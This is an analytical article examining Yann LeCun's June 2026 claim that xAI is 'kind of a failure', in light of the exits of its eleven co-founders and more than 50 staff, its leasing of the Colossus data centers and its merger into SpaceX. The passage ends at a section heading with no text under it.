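# The departure of xAI's co-founders and Yann LeCun's June 2026 judgment that the company is "kind of a failure"

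## What LeCun said in June 2026 and the company he was judging

On 18 June 2026 the computer scientist Yann LeCun told the American business channel CNBC that xAI, Elon Musk's artificial-intelligence company, was "kind of a failure". He gave the interview in Paris during VivaTech, a technology conference that drew 180,000 people, according to Nolan (2026) in *Europe's AI wake-up call*.

xAI makes Grok, a family of large language models and the chatbot that runs on them. A large language model is a system that learns from an enormous body of text to predict the next word, and in doing so becomes able to answer questions, write and program. Musk started the company in 2023 with eleven co-founders, and all eleven had gone by the time LeCun spoke. (Reports that mention twelve founders are counting Musk.) LeCun gave their going as the reason for his verdict, and he added that xAI would not be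 able to compete with OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, or with Anthropic, which makes Claude. He did not spare those two either: AI companies were all selling their services at a loss, he said, and would have to raise prices or cut costs to avoid a "big bubble explosion".

### The wording

News outlets quoted the remark differently. eWeek's *LeCun Calls Musk's xAI a 'Failure', Warns of AI Bubble Burst* (2026) quotes "xAI is kind of a failure, frankly" and paraphrases the reason, that the founding team had departed. TechSpot's *Yann LeCun says xAI is "kind of a failure"* (2026) extends the quotation through "because the founding team has" and adds "departed" outside the quotation marks. Two days later, Tech Newsday's *AI pioneer Yann LeCun calls Elon Musk's xAI a 'failure'* (2026) quoted the whole clause, including "departed". The Next Web's *The 'godfather of AI' called xAI a failure* has different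 wording, "The founding team has left, or was fired", and notes that LeCun conceded some uncertainty.

LeCun probably changed course mid-sentence, and a reporter added "departed" to complete it, which was later quoted as his own word. The Next Web closes the quotation marks just before "departed", and a writer would have little reason to do that if LeCun had said it. The Next Web's version is therefore the one to work from, though it is awkward to quote.

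It is also a different remark, because "departed" suggests that the co-founders lost faith in the company and left. If Musk fired some of them, he had lost faith in them, and replacing them may have either damaged the laboratory or improved it. Musk says he was fixing it. In a post of 12 March 2026, which Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) quotes, he wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and was now "being rebuilt from the foundations up". LeCun's hesitation was fair in at least one case. Ross Nordeen, the last co-founder to go, abruptly lost access to xAI's systems and the company group chat, and *AI Pioneer Yann LeCun Calls xAI a 'Failure'* (Dellinger, 2026) cites a report that Musk had forced him out.

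LeCun may have meant "kind of" as a real qualification, but he uses the phrase twice more in his next quoted sentence, along with a "sort of", so it could as easily be a habit of speech. Most headlines left it out. He didn't hedge when asked directly whether he believed xAI could compete at the frontier, meaning among the small group of companies with the most capable models. He replied "No, I don't", eWeek reports.

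### Four claims

His case against xAI comes down to these:

1. The founding team is gone.
2. Musk treated that team in a way that now makes top researchers hard to hire.
3. xAI rents out its data centers because it cannot otherwise recover what they cost.
4. xAI cannot compete with OpenAI and Anthropic at the frontier.

Together, LeCun's remarks suggest that frontier models depend on a fairly small number of very good researchers, and that Musk lost his and cannot replace them. His models therefore fall behind, and other people end up using the machines he bought to train them. LeCun did not lay out the argument step by step, and one step does not guarantee the next. A company could lose every founder and still hire well, and it could still lag after hiring well.

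Anyone can check the founders' departures name by name. LeCun's claim about hiring is much harder to test because it also asserts a cause. He said Musk's position was "very, very difficult" because Musk had "not behaved in sort of very good ways" toward the previous team. Confirming that would require evidence that strong researchers were turning xAI down, and that they were doing so because of how Musk had treated their predecessors. Pay, working hours, or a preference for whichever laboratory has the best models could produce the same refusals. In the published quotations, LeCun gives no examples of researchers who said no or of the bad behavior. The founders have not supplied any either, and Dellinger remarks that none of them had much to say when they left.

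It is undisputed that xAI rents out its data centers. Google and Anthropic both pay to use computing capacity at its two large sites in Memphis, Tennessee, called Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. LeCun's fuller wording, in Dellinger's report, is that Musk rents the infrastructure out "because that's the only way he can recoup the costs". The word "only" is doubtful, because a company might lease its chips to rivals either because too few people wanted its own models or because the rivals offered more than it could earn by using the chips itself, and outsiders can't easily tell which. *"AI教父"杨立昆锐评马斯克* (2026), a report from the Chinese finance portal 金融界, takes LeCun to mean that the leasing exposes xAI's weak position. He surely did mean that, but whether the leasing does show weakness depends on the contracts and on how much Grok brings in.

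LeCun's claim about competing is a loose forecast, since he set no date and did not say what competing consists of. His remark that he was "not very positive about the prospect of xAI" is also about the future. A laboratory can match its rivals on tests and still have few paying customers. Techzine notes that businesses had not yet widely adopted Grok, while Claude had done particularly well with them. But LeCun spoke of the frontier, which normally refers to what the models can do.

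### What kind of failure

LeCun did not say how he measured failure, and the word covers at least three things here. A team fails when the people who formed it no longer work together. A research program fails when its models fall behind the best and its ideas are no longer useful to anyone. A business fails when it cannot cover its costs and nobody will keep funding it.

The departures are conclusive evidence of failure only for the founding team. They are some evidence about the research program, but how much depends on who replaced the founders and what the replacements then built. They show very little about the business. Leasing its computers to competitors suggests that xAI has given up some of its ambition as a research laboratory, though finding two very rich customers for expensive facilities was a sensible business decision. LeCun counts the leases as a symptom of failure, which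 suggests that he was thinking mainly of the laboratory. But he also talks about recouping costs, which concerns the business, and he doesn't keep the two separate in the interview.

LeCun was not the only prominent critic to make a sweeping judgment of xAI that month. Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, called xAI "a complete train wreck" on a podcast and said that SpaceX, the rocket company that by then owned xAI, "isn't an AI company". Hoffman attributed the "train wreck" description to Musk, but Musk's post in March was milder. In it, he admitted that xAI had been built badly the first time and promised to rebuild it. Hoffman also spent a decade on the board of Microsoft, a large shareholder in OpenAI, so his verdict is no more neutral than LeCun's and adds little independent support to it.

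### LeCun's standing, his interest and his quarrel with Musk

LeCun has better credentials for this judgment than most commentators. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and newspapers call the three of them the "godfathers" of AI. Techzine traces his reputation largely to his 1990s work on convolutional neural networks, which learn to pick out patterns in data such as images. He then led AI research at Meta, the owner of Facebook, for more than a decade. During that time he oversaw the development of Meta's Llama language models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Yann LeCun's new startup AMI Labs raises $1.03B to train world models* (2026). So he has run an organization of roughly the kind he was judging and hired in the same market. His opinion that researchers are wary of Musk carries some weight even without particulars,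 although he never worked at xAI.

LeCun also has a financial stake in the wider argument. He left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI Labs, in Paris. In March 2026 the company raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the investment, from investors that included Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). AMI Labs is trying to build what LeCun calls world models, which learn how the world behaves and predict how an action will change it, whereas a language model learns from text which word is likely to come next. World models are meant to have, among other things, an understanding of physics and a lasting memory (Smith, 2025).

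LeCun told CNBC that he did not expect "generalized reliable agentic systems" until they are built on world models. (An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks by itself.) On that view, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic have all bet on the wrong technology, and investors would do better to back an alternative such as AMI Labs. The Next Web calls him "the least disinterested person to say it", but concedes that this does not make him wrong. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun warns AI labs like OpenAI and Anthropic* is more cautious about whether he would benefit. If investors abandoned language models, some of their money might go to his research, but the whole market might also cool and hurt AMI Labs.

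LeCun has a commercial reason to criticize every company that sells language models, but no obvious commercial reason to rank xAI below OpenAI and Anthropic, which are larger obstacles to his own program. That ranking was his main point about xAI. He may also have a narrower interest in hiring, since AMI Labs needs researchers too and gains a little if they come to see Musk as a bad employer. But if anything biased his judgment of xAI in particular, his history with Musk is the more likely cause.

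That history goes back at least to May 2024, when Musk had just raised $6 billion for xAI and was appealing for scientists who wanted to pursue the truth "without regard to popularity or political correctness". Xataka On's *Elon Musk and Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Are Openly at War* reproduces LeCun's reply, a mock advertisement that begins "Join xAI if you can stand a boss who" and goes on to list Musk's faults. Musk asked what science LeCun had done in the past five years. LeCun pointed to more than 80 technical papers since January 2022, and Musk replied, "That's nothing, you're going soft. Try harder!" LeCun later called the exchange "holiday fun", according to Gizmodo (2024), though its writer found it more hostile than that. Musk has also said that LeCun has been "out of touch with AI for a long time".

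LeCun has never disliked everything Musk owns, which suggests that his 2026 remark about xAI was not simply meant to hurt Musk. In 2024 he said he liked Musk's cars, rockets, solar panels and satellite network, but disliked "his vengeful politics, his conspiracy theories, and his hype" (SiliconANGLE, 2024). He made much the same distinction in the CNBC interview, where he praised SpaceX and said that the driving software in his own Tesla was useful, though not the full self-driving its name promises (金融界).

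LeCun was telling researchers not to work for Musk nearly two years before the last co-founder left, so his opinion of Musk as a boss cannot have come from the completed exodus he cited in Paris. Dellinger treats the departures as bearing him out, but one could equally say that he had made up his mind and found the evidence afterwards. The interview doesn't show which reading is right, but most of his claims can be checked without knowing his motives, including whether eleven people left, what the leases pay and how Grok scores against Claude. His interest is a reason to doubt him where his word is the only evidence, chiefly on the claim that Musk's conduct is what keeps good researchers away.

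Neither xAI nor SpaceX commented, according to The Next Web. The coverage includes no new response from Musk. Several outlets printed his remark that LeCun is out of touch alongside the interview, but that remark is older, and eWeek presents it that way.

### The company in June 2026

Two acquisitions had changed xAI between 2023, when it was a startup, and LeCun's judgment in June 2026. xAI bought the parent company of X, formerly Twitter, on 28 March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI, including X, on 2 February 2026. Both dates come from SpaceX's share prospectus, as reported in *SpaceX Files Its S-1* (2026). Investors in xAI received 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each xAI share, according to Reuters' *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* (2026).

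When SpaceX bought xAI, the deal valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion, for a combined $1.25 trillion (Bloomberg, *Musk's SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation*, 2026). Some reports attach the total to xAI alone. *"AI教父"最新警告*, 卜淑情's account of the LeCun interview on the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, makes this mistake, and Gerut's headline, *Elon Musk's SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion* (2026), can be misread the same way. The error overstates xAI's value fivefold and makes LeCun's verdict more startling.

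Even the $250 billion figure came from an agreement between Musk's own companies. Musk said the purpose of the merger was to build data centers in orbit, where he expects computing to be cheapest. Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) gives a plainer motive in its title. It reports that xAI had billions of dollars of debt and little revenue, much of it from Musk's other businesses, and that regulators were looking into the company after its chatbot spread sexualized images.

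Before the purchase, xAI could have run out of money with those debts, but as a division of SpaceX it can lose a great deal for as long as its parent company is willing to cover the losses. By mid-June, SpaceX had sold shares to the public and their price was climbing. The purchase also made xAI's finances harder to judge from outside. SpaceX's published accounts include xAI in an "AI segment", which had an operating loss of $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Because X came with xAI, that loss can't be attributed to Grok alone.

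On 6 May 2026 Musk wrote that xAI "will be dissolved as a separate company" and become SpaceXAI, according to Xinhua's *Musk says xAI to no longer operate as separate company* (2026). The same day, the company announced that Anthropic would use Colossus 1. Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026) reports that the formal change came on 6 July, a little over two weeks after LeCun spoke in Paris.

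## When each of the eleven co-founders left, 2024 to March 2026

Three of xAI's eleven co-founders left between April 2024 and August 2025, and the other eight left between 20 January and 27 March 2026. The table lists them in order of departure, with what the press had reported by December 2026 about what they did next. A dash means that the coverage of the departures does not include the information.

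| Co-founder | Came from | Work at xAI | Left | Reason he gave | Next position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyle Kosic | OpenAI | Infrastructure | April 2024 | — | Technical staff at OpenAI |
| Christian Szegedy | Google | — | February 2025 | — | — |
| Igor Babuschkin | DeepMind, OpenAI | Chief engineer | August 2025 | To start an investment firm | Founder of River AI |
| Greg Yang | Microsoft | — | 20 January 2026 | Lyme disease | Informal adviser to xAI |
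| Tony Wu | Google | Reasoning, foundation models | 9 February 2026 | "Next chapter" | — |
| Jimmy Ba | University of Toronto | Research and safety | 10 February 2026 | To "recalibrate" | — |
| Toby Pohlen | DeepMind | Computer use, Macrohard | About 26 February 2026 | — | — |
| Zihang Dai | Google | Coding | Week of 9 March 2026 | — | Co-founder of Epochal |
| Guodong Zhang | DeepMind | Coding, image generation | 12 March 2026 | — | Co-founder of Epochal |
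| Manuel Kroiss | — | Pretraining, coding | Reported 25 March 2026 | — | Co-founder of Epochal |
| Ross Nordeen | Tesla | Operations | 27 March 2026 | — | — |

### Eight, eleven or twelve founders

Press reports give three different sizes for the founding team. Musk recruited eleven people, and most reports of twelve founders include Musk. The difference matters because many headlines in February 2026 announced that half the founders had gone. Outlook Business' *Elon Musk Loses Half of his xAI Founding Team*, for example, lists six of twelve founders as remaining, but one of those six was Musk. Six of the eleven people he had recruited had already left.

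The figure of twelve founders, which includes Musk, led some reporters into mistakes in March. By the middle of the month nine co-founders had left and two remained, but The Next Web wrote that ten of twelve had left. Subtracting the remaining two from twelve gives ten, but this counts Musk among the departures. *Musk ousts more xAI founders as AI coding effort falters, FT reports* (Babu, 2026), a Reuters summary of a Financial Times story, makes a similar mistake in saying that twelve co-founders helped Musk set up the company, when eleven did. The Decoder correctly reported six exits since January, with only Kroiss and Nordeen remaining alongside Musk.

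The count of eight probably comes from Business Insider's *The cofounder shakeup at xAI is vintage Elon Musk*, which correctly calls Nordeen the eighth co-founder to leave in under three months. The headline of TelecomLive's *xAI final co-founder Ross Nordeen departs* changes this to "all 8 co-founders", although the article itself says there were eleven.

### The first three, April 2024 to August 2025

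Kyle Kosic, an engineer, was the first to leave, in April 2024 according to his LinkedIn profile. He returned to OpenAI, where he had worked before xAI, while Musk was suing it. Mathews (2024), in *One of the original employees at Elon Musk’s xAI has left*, broke the story on 28 June 2024, citing the profile and confirmation from OpenAI that he had rejoined. Nolan (2026), in *X-odus*, and other later accounts date his exit to mid-2024, but that is when the news came out.

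Kosic had worked on infrastructure, the machines and software used to train and run models. xAI was raising money that spring, and the slides it sent to investors, which Mathews obtained, featured Kosic prominently as a founding member. About a month after he left, the company announced that it had raised $6 billion at a valuation of $24 billion. Neither he nor xAI explained why he left. The other founders all still seemed to be at the company, which had about 100 people.

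Christian Szegedy, formerly of Google, left in February 2025. Accounts that mention him give almost no detail about his job or his reasons for leaving. The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026) calls his exit "an early signal", a judgment made with hindsight in March 2026.

Igor Babuschkin's departure in August 2025 looks like the most serious of these early losses. He had worked at OpenAI and Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind. The Next Web describes him as xAI's chief engineer. He left to start a venture capital firm, according to Nolan.

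The first three departures would hardly have been news on their own. AI researchers often move to a rival or start something of their own, as Nolan points out, and a young company is not obviously in trouble if it loses three of its eleven founders in its first two and a half years.

### January and February 2026

On 20 January 2026 Greg Yang, who had come from Microsoft, wrote on X that he was stepping down because he had Lyme disease. He would stay on as an informal adviser while he recovered, according to Bloomberg's *xAI Co-Founder Yang Leaves Musk’s Startup After Lyme Diagnosis* (2026). Yang thought he had probably caught the disease long before, but he noticed no symptoms until he pushed himself "hard building xAI" and weakened his immune system. No other founder gave so clear a reason for leaving. His post is also slight evidence about how people worked at xAI, though he didn't say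 that anyone had made him work that hard.

SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February. A week later Tony Wu left, and Jimmy Ba followed him within a day.

Reports disagree about the date of Wu's announcement. Nolan gives Monday 9 February, The Information, a technology news site, gives "early Tuesday", and The Next Web gives 10 February. A post made late on Monday night in California would appear early on Tuesday in New York and on Tuesday morning in Europe, so all three probably describe the same post, made on 9 February local time.

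Wu ran the team working on reasoning, a model's ability to work through a problem in steps before it answers. He was also responsible for the company's foundation models, the large general models on which it builds its products, and reported directly to Musk, according to The Decoder (2026). In his farewell post, which APH Networks' *Elon Musk's xAI Is Having Trouble Holding on to Cofounders* reproduces from PCMag, he said it was time for his next chapter and that "a small team armed with AIs can move mountains". It sounds as if he had a small company in mind, but Free Press Journal's *xAI Co-Founder Tony Yuhuai Wu Reportedly Buys ₹670 Crore California Mansion* (2026), a profile from August, mentions no new job.

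Ba had the best-known publication of the eleven. In 2014 he co-wrote the paper that introduced Adam, a method for adjusting a neural network's internal numbers as it learns. The Next Web calls it the most-cited paper in AI, with more than 95,000 citations. At xAI he led research and safety. In a post on 10 February, Nolan reports, he thanked Musk and promised to "continue to stay close as a friend of the team". He added that it was time to "recalibrate my gradient on the big picture", a joke about the gradient, which methods like Adam use to determine which way to adjust the numbers. He also predicted that AI systems able to improve themselves would probably be running within a year.

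Ba had supervised Wu's doctorate at the University of Toronto, according to Free Press Journal. None of the coverage reports that they planned to leave together.

Toby Pohlen, another founder from DeepMind, led xAI's work on computer use, in which a model operates a computer much as a person would. In February he took charge of Macrohard, a project to have AI agents do the work of an entire software company. He left after sixteen days, according to *Musk orders new cuts in xAI after coding failure*, the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore's account of the same Financial Times story that Reuters summarized. If he was appointed when Musk announced the reorganization on 10 or 11 February, he left on 26 or 27 February.

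### March 2026

Zihang Dai and Guodong Zhang, who worked on Grok Code, xAI's tool for programmers, left within days of each other. Zhang announced his exit on X on Thursday 12 March, as Bloomberg reported the next day. Dai's date is less certain. Babu, writing on Friday 13 March, says he left earlier that week. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), drawing on Business Insider in *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*, puts both exits in the same week. Business Today's *Amid xAI co-founder exits, Elon Musk poaches key engineers* seems to place Dai's a week earlier, and notes that his X profile no longer had the xAI badge. The week of 9 March has better support, though Dai may have stopped work some days before reporters heard about it.

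Reports also differ on what Zhang ran. Business Insider says he led both Grok Code and Grok Imagine, the company's image and video generator, while Bloomberg mentions only the image product. Il Sole 24 Ore calls him head of pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of making a language model, in which the model learns from a very large body of text. The Next Web says Manuel Kroiss held that job. Zhang may have run pretraining earlier and handed it over. But the English version of the Italian article is an AI translation, and the other reports agree well enough that by March he was responsible for images and probably for code.

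Kroiss was next. Business Insider reported on Wednesday 25 March that he had told people he was leaving, according to *Elon Musk's last co-founder reportedly leaves xAI* (2026), which first appeared on TechCrunch. TelecomLive's *Meet Manuel Kroiss* attributes the information to insiders. His last day at work could have been earlier or later than the date of the report. Besides leading pretraining, he had worked on the coding effort with Dai and Zhang.

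Ross Nordeen, the last of the eleven, left on Friday 27 March. He was 36 and had been a technical program manager on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, before he joined xAI in 2023. He was a longtime friend of Musk's cousin James and had helped with Musk's takeover of Twitter in 2022. One former colleague described him to Business Insider as "Musk's handler". His role at xAI seems to have been to get Musk's decisions carried out rather than to invent better models.

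The Next Web is slightly wrong to describe all eleven co-founders who left as researchers, because Nordeen was a manager and Kosic was an infrastructure engineer. LeCun's argument is about top researchers, so these two exits support it less directly than Ba's or Wu's.

### The jobs they had done

By the end of March 2026, xAI had lost the people who led reasoning, pretraining, coding, image generation and computer use, as well as Ba, who had led research. Pretraining gives a model much of its knowledge, and work on reasoning helps it apply that knowledge to difficult problems. The Decoder reports that Musk had admitted at a conference shortly before that Grok trailed Google, Anthropic and OpenAI in coding, and that xAI aimed to close the gap by the middle of 2026.

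According to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026), Musk divided xAI into four areas in February: the Grok chatbot and its voice product, coding, Imagine, and Macrohard. Pohlen led Macrohard and, according to Business Insider, Zhang led both coding and Imagine. Within about a month of the announcement, three of the four areas had lost the co-founder in charge. The coverage doesn't name any founder as head of the chatbot area.

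At least five of the eight co-founders who left in 2026 were still running important teams, though one or two of them had less to run by the end. Their teams could keep working without them. Musk plainly thought that some of the founders were not good at their jobs, and he may have been right.

### Resignation or dismissal

LeCun said that the founding team had left "or was fired", and he was right not to choose.

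Kosic, Babuschkin and Yang appear to have resigned. Kosic left for another job, and Babuschkin left to start a firm. Yang spoke publicly about his illness and stayed on as an adviser, a role companies don't usually offer to someone they have just fired. Szegedy probably resigned too, though the only evidence is that none of the reports suggests otherwise.

It is less clear why Wu and Ba left. Both announced their own departures, and Ba's post was especially warm, but that is weak evidence of his reasons. A departing founder has a motive to be polite if he still owns part of the company or will soon be looking for investors or colleagues. Business Insider reports that both men's roles had shrunk, but doesn't explain how it knows. The Financial Times reported tension over demands to improve the performance of xAI's models. The Next Web repeats this about Ba with a "reportedly", while Outlook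 Business says in its summary that such tensions "triggered" both exits, a stronger claim than the evidence supports. The parts of the two farewell posts quoted in the press don't mention any such tension.

Theo Wayt of The Information offered a description that may suit them better than either word. He wrote that when Musk concentrates on a problem, people lose their jobs, either because he fires them or because he "makes their lives so miserable they quit". Wayt said this "seems" to have happened again that week. Based on his reporting on Musk's dissatisfaction with Grok's progress, he expected more senior people to leave. Five more founders left in the next seven weeks.

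The evidence about Zhang is more specific. Two people familiar with the decision told the Financial Times that Musk had relieved him of his main duties, and that Zhang, who had taken the blame for problems with the coding product, then told colleagues he was leaving (Babu). By that account he resigned after a demotion, so the word "ousts" in the Reuters headline goes further than the article's reporting on Zhang. His public announcement confirms that he left but not why, so the evidence for the demotion comes only from the two unnamed people. They are unlikely to have invented it, since Musk was openly complaining about the product.

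Dai worked on the same product and left in the same week, but he may not have left for the same reason. Musk had brought in managers from SpaceX and Tesla to audit xAI, and they dismissed several employees whose work they judged inadequate. No report puts Dai among those dismissed. It's also unclear why Pohlen left. After only sixteen days of trying to build an artificial software company, he could have been pushed out for failing or decided he didn't want to do it. Kroiss probably resigned, since he told people in advance that he was leaving, but that account is second-hand.

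Nordeen is the co-founder most likely to have been dismissed. He lost access to the company's systems, though many companies also cut off people who resign, especially in an industry that worries about leaks. He also announced nothing, and he disappeared from a group chat with Musk and hundreds of engineers. His only public comment seems to have been a photograph of a hiking trail captioned "Touching some grass", internet slang for spending time away from a screen. The former colleague who called him Musk's handler had expected him to "go down with the ship". Asia Business Daily's *All 11 xAI Co-Founders Leave Company After Three Years* says that he resigned, but it cites Business Insider, whose longer article on the shake-up describes the lost access and never uses the word "resigned".

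Musk probably dismissed one of the eleven co-founders, apparently demoted another until he quit, and may have pressured two more enough that they did not leave entirely by choice. The Next Web therefore went too far when it concluded in March that every one of the founders had "chosen to leave". It used that claim to argue that xAI's problems were organizational, and the argument may still be sound.

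### Musk's explanations

Musk first explained the departures at an all-staff meeting in the week that Wu and Ba left. AIChief's *Musk Says xAI Exits Were 'Push,' Not Poaching*, a summary of a TechCrunch article, puts the meeting on Tuesday evening, but Bloomberg puts it on Wednesday. If it was Tuesday, Musk spoke within hours of Ba's announcement. He said that xAI had reached a certain size and that he was "organizing the company to be more effective at this scale". He added that some people suit the early stage of a company better than the later ones, in remarks that the New York Times reported and Quiroz-Gutierrez paraphrases. He also wrote on X that the reorganization had required parting with some people.

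That last phrase is the closest Musk came to saying he had fired founders, and Business Insider thought one of his posts appeared to suggest it. But he named nobody, and at least seven other members of the technical staff had said publicly that they had left since the start of the year, according to Newser's *Musk Responds to a Mass Exodus at xAI*, so "some people" need not have included Wu or Ba. TechCrunch, which Newser quotes, suspected that he was "reframing the exits as necessary rather than a problem". He had an obvious reason to do so, because SpaceX was preparing to sell shares to the public and investors would rather hear that he had chosen to cut staff than that his best scientists had quit.

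The idea that some people suit only a company's early days does not explain why Yang or Pohlen left. It is reasonable in general, since a good researcher may enjoy working with ten colleagues and hate managing two hundred. But Yang was ill, and Musk had given Pohlen one of the four areas of the new structure, presumably because he thought Pohlen suited the later stage. Pohlen left little more than two weeks after that.

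In February, Musk's explanation was that the founders had been the right people for a stage that was now over. By 12 March, the day Zhang announced his exit, he was faulting the work done in that stage. He wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around", and likened the rebuilding to an earlier one at Tesla. Both explanations could be true of different people, but the second is much harsher on the founders, and on Musk, who had been in charge of them throughout.

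Musk's March statement that the company was badly built is also a reason to doubt that the exits were purely a loss. If he was right, some of the people who built it may have needed replacing. But outsiders have only his word for how much of the fault was theirs, and he made the statement after nine of the eleven co-founders had left, when it was convenient for him to believe it.

### What the founders did next

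Dai, Zhang and Kroiss, who had all worked on xAI's coding effort and left within about three weeks of one another, launched Epochal on 24 November 2026, a startup intended to teach AI to forecast events. Zhang invested $100 million of his own money, according to *Three xAI co-founders launch Epochal to teach AI to predict the future* (Constantin, 2026). Epochal's first product, Time Portal, lets an AI agent browse the web as it stood at a chosen moment in the past thirty years, so the agent can practice predicting an event without being able to look up the outcome.

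Epochal tested this by having agents forecast the answers to 347 live questions from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Some weeks later, it put the same questions to agents inside Time Portal. The two sets of forecasts had a correlation of 0.98, which shows that the simulated past is a good substitute for the real one, though it doesn't measure how accurate the forecasts were.

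The partnership suggests that whatever went wrong in March was not mainly a quarrel among the founders, since three people who had just been through a product's failure together still wanted to work with one another. But eight months passed before the launch, so they may have formed the plan only later.

Babuschkin also founded another company, River AI. He incorporated it in Nevada in April 2026, and by August it had raised $1.1 billion in a round led by General Catalyst and AMP PBC that included Nvidia, Axios (2026) reported. According to The Next Web's *River AI raised $1.1bn*, the company helps businesses adapt open-weight models, which anyone can download, and keep the adapted versions instead of renting a model from a large laboratory.

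When Nordeen left, Charles Elson, an expert on corporate governance, told Business Insider that founders who leave shortly before a company goes public are either cashing out or have lost faith in the management. Some of the co-founders certainly had money. Besides Zhang's $100 million, Wu reportedly spent about $70 million on a Californian estate with its own golf course, though he has not confirmed the purchase. But both reports date from after SpaceX's share sale, and they don't show that either man left to get rich. Wealth may only have made it easier to leave a demanding boss. Elson's two explanations also omit illness and dismissal, which together probably account for at least two of the eleven departures.

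Kosic is the only co-founder in these reports who went to OpenAI or Anthropic, the two companies LeCun ranked above xAI. Hiring departed founders therefore does not seem to have given either company much of what xAI lost.

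## The other researchers who left and the people hired in their place, to June 2026

Besides the co-founders, more than 50 researchers and engineers who worked on Grok left xAI between SpaceX's purchase of the company in February 2026 and the middle of May, according to several people who spoke to The Information. LeCun's second claim was that Musk's treatment of the founding team now makes top researchers hard to hire. xAI had to replace the people who left or manage without them, so by June there should have been some sign of whether good people were still joining.

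### Who left

Senior people had been leaving since 2025, among them the general counsel, the finance chief and the head of product engineering. The next finance chief, Anthony Armstrong, left in April 2026, according to The Information's chart of the company's management. Losing a second finance chief so soon is awkward for a company about to sell shares to the public, but LeCun was talking about the people who train models.

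In February, at least eleven people, including Wu and Ba, announced on X within about a week that they had left, according to TechCrunch. The table lists the other nine, as well as Armstrong; Devin Kim, an engineer who later sued the company; and Haotian Liu, whose exit Bloomberg reported together with Zhang's.

| Name | Work at xAI | Left or announced | Stated reason or plans |
|---|---|---|---|
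| Devin Kim | Post-training | September 2025 | Says Ba fired him |
| Roland Gavrilescu | Engineer | November 2025 | To start a company, Nuraline |
| Vahid Kazemi | Machine learning | Shortly before the SpaceX purchase | To start something new |
| Ayush Jaiswal | Engineer | 6 February 2026 | Time with family |
| Shayan Salehian | Product infrastructure, post-training | 7 February | To start something new |
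| Simon Zhai | Technical staff | 9 February | — |
| Hang Gao | Grok Imagine | 10 February | — |
| Chace Lee | Macrohard | 10 February | A short rest |
| Andrew Ma | X's feeds and search | 11 February | Undecided |
| Radhakrishnan Venkataramani | Reasoning, coding | 12 February | — |
| Haotian Liu | Worked with Zhang | March 2026 | — |
| Anthony Armstrong | Finance chief | April 2026 | — |

TechCrunch's count of eleven departures overstates what xAI lost that week. Gavrilescu had left in November and posted about it again in February, and Kazemi had left a few weeks earlier. Ma's work on X had little to do with Grok. Excluding these three and the two co-founders leaves six of the eleven.

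Some of those six had important jobs. Salehian worked on post-training, the stage after pretraining in which a company shapes how its model behaves. Venkataramani had spent eight months on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it when its answers succeed, and was using it to improve xAI's coding model. His departure came at a bad time because coding was what Musk was most unhappy about.

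The press counts rose quickly after that. On 11 February Nolan counted at least six departed researchers besides the co-founders, and a month later Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that about a dozen senior engineers had left. Reporters were not counting in the same way, so the jump to more than 50 in May doesn't necessarily mean that departures sped up sharply. The February lists came mostly from people who had posted farewells, whereas The Information's sources also knew about people who left quietly. Some of the 50 may well have left in February without anyone outside the company noticing.

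### Fifty out of how many

In February, TechCrunch put xAI's whole workforce at more than 1,000 and thought the exits it had counted were unlikely to affect what the company could do in the short term. Fifty people would be about 5 percent of that workforce, but all 50 worked on Grok's models and not all of the 1,000 did, so the share of model staff who left is higher. The reports give no figure for technical staff alone. If 300 people were working on the models, xAI lost a sixth of them in three and a half months, and if 500 were, it lost a tenth. Either would be a heavy loss in such a short time, though a laboratory could survive it.

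The Information's total also combines layoffs, firings and resignations, with no breakdown. A resignation is some evidence for LeCun's view that good people don't want to work for Musk, but a firing is evidence only that Musk didn't want the researcher, and he might have been right. According to the article's headline, Meta and Thinking Machines, an AI startup, were hiring people from xAI. Both can choose among many applicants, so Musk was probably not just getting rid of weak staff.

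### What happened to the work

The departures affected Macrohard most visibly. Lee, a member of its founding team, announced his exit on 10 February. Pohlen took charge around then and left within three weeks. By mid-March xAI had reportedly put the project on "pause". Quiroz-Gutierrez, who calls Macrohard the company's biggest AI bet, blames the pause on the loss of talent.

The pause was short, at least on paper. In its draft share prospectus of 7 May, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), SpaceX told regulators that it was developing Macrohard "in partnership with Tesla". Grok is to direct a group of specialized agents that use ordinary office software through the same windows and buttons as a person, so nobody has to build a separate connection to each program. Tesla is to contribute low-cost processors and its experience with AI that acts in the physical world. The prospectus is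 good evidence that xAI had not abandoned the project, but most of the description is in the future tense, so it gives little indication of how much of the project existed.

Pohlen's exit may not have caused the pause. Musk could have stopped xAI's version because he had already decided to build it with Tesla, and Pohlen could have left because of that decision. The reports give the sequence of events but little information about the cause.

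Grok Imagine lost a lot of experience in about a month when Gao left in February and Zhang and Liu left in March. The remaining team was probably still large, because SpaceX's AI group later laid off around 60 people when it dismissed most of the team, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*.

### What former staff said about the company

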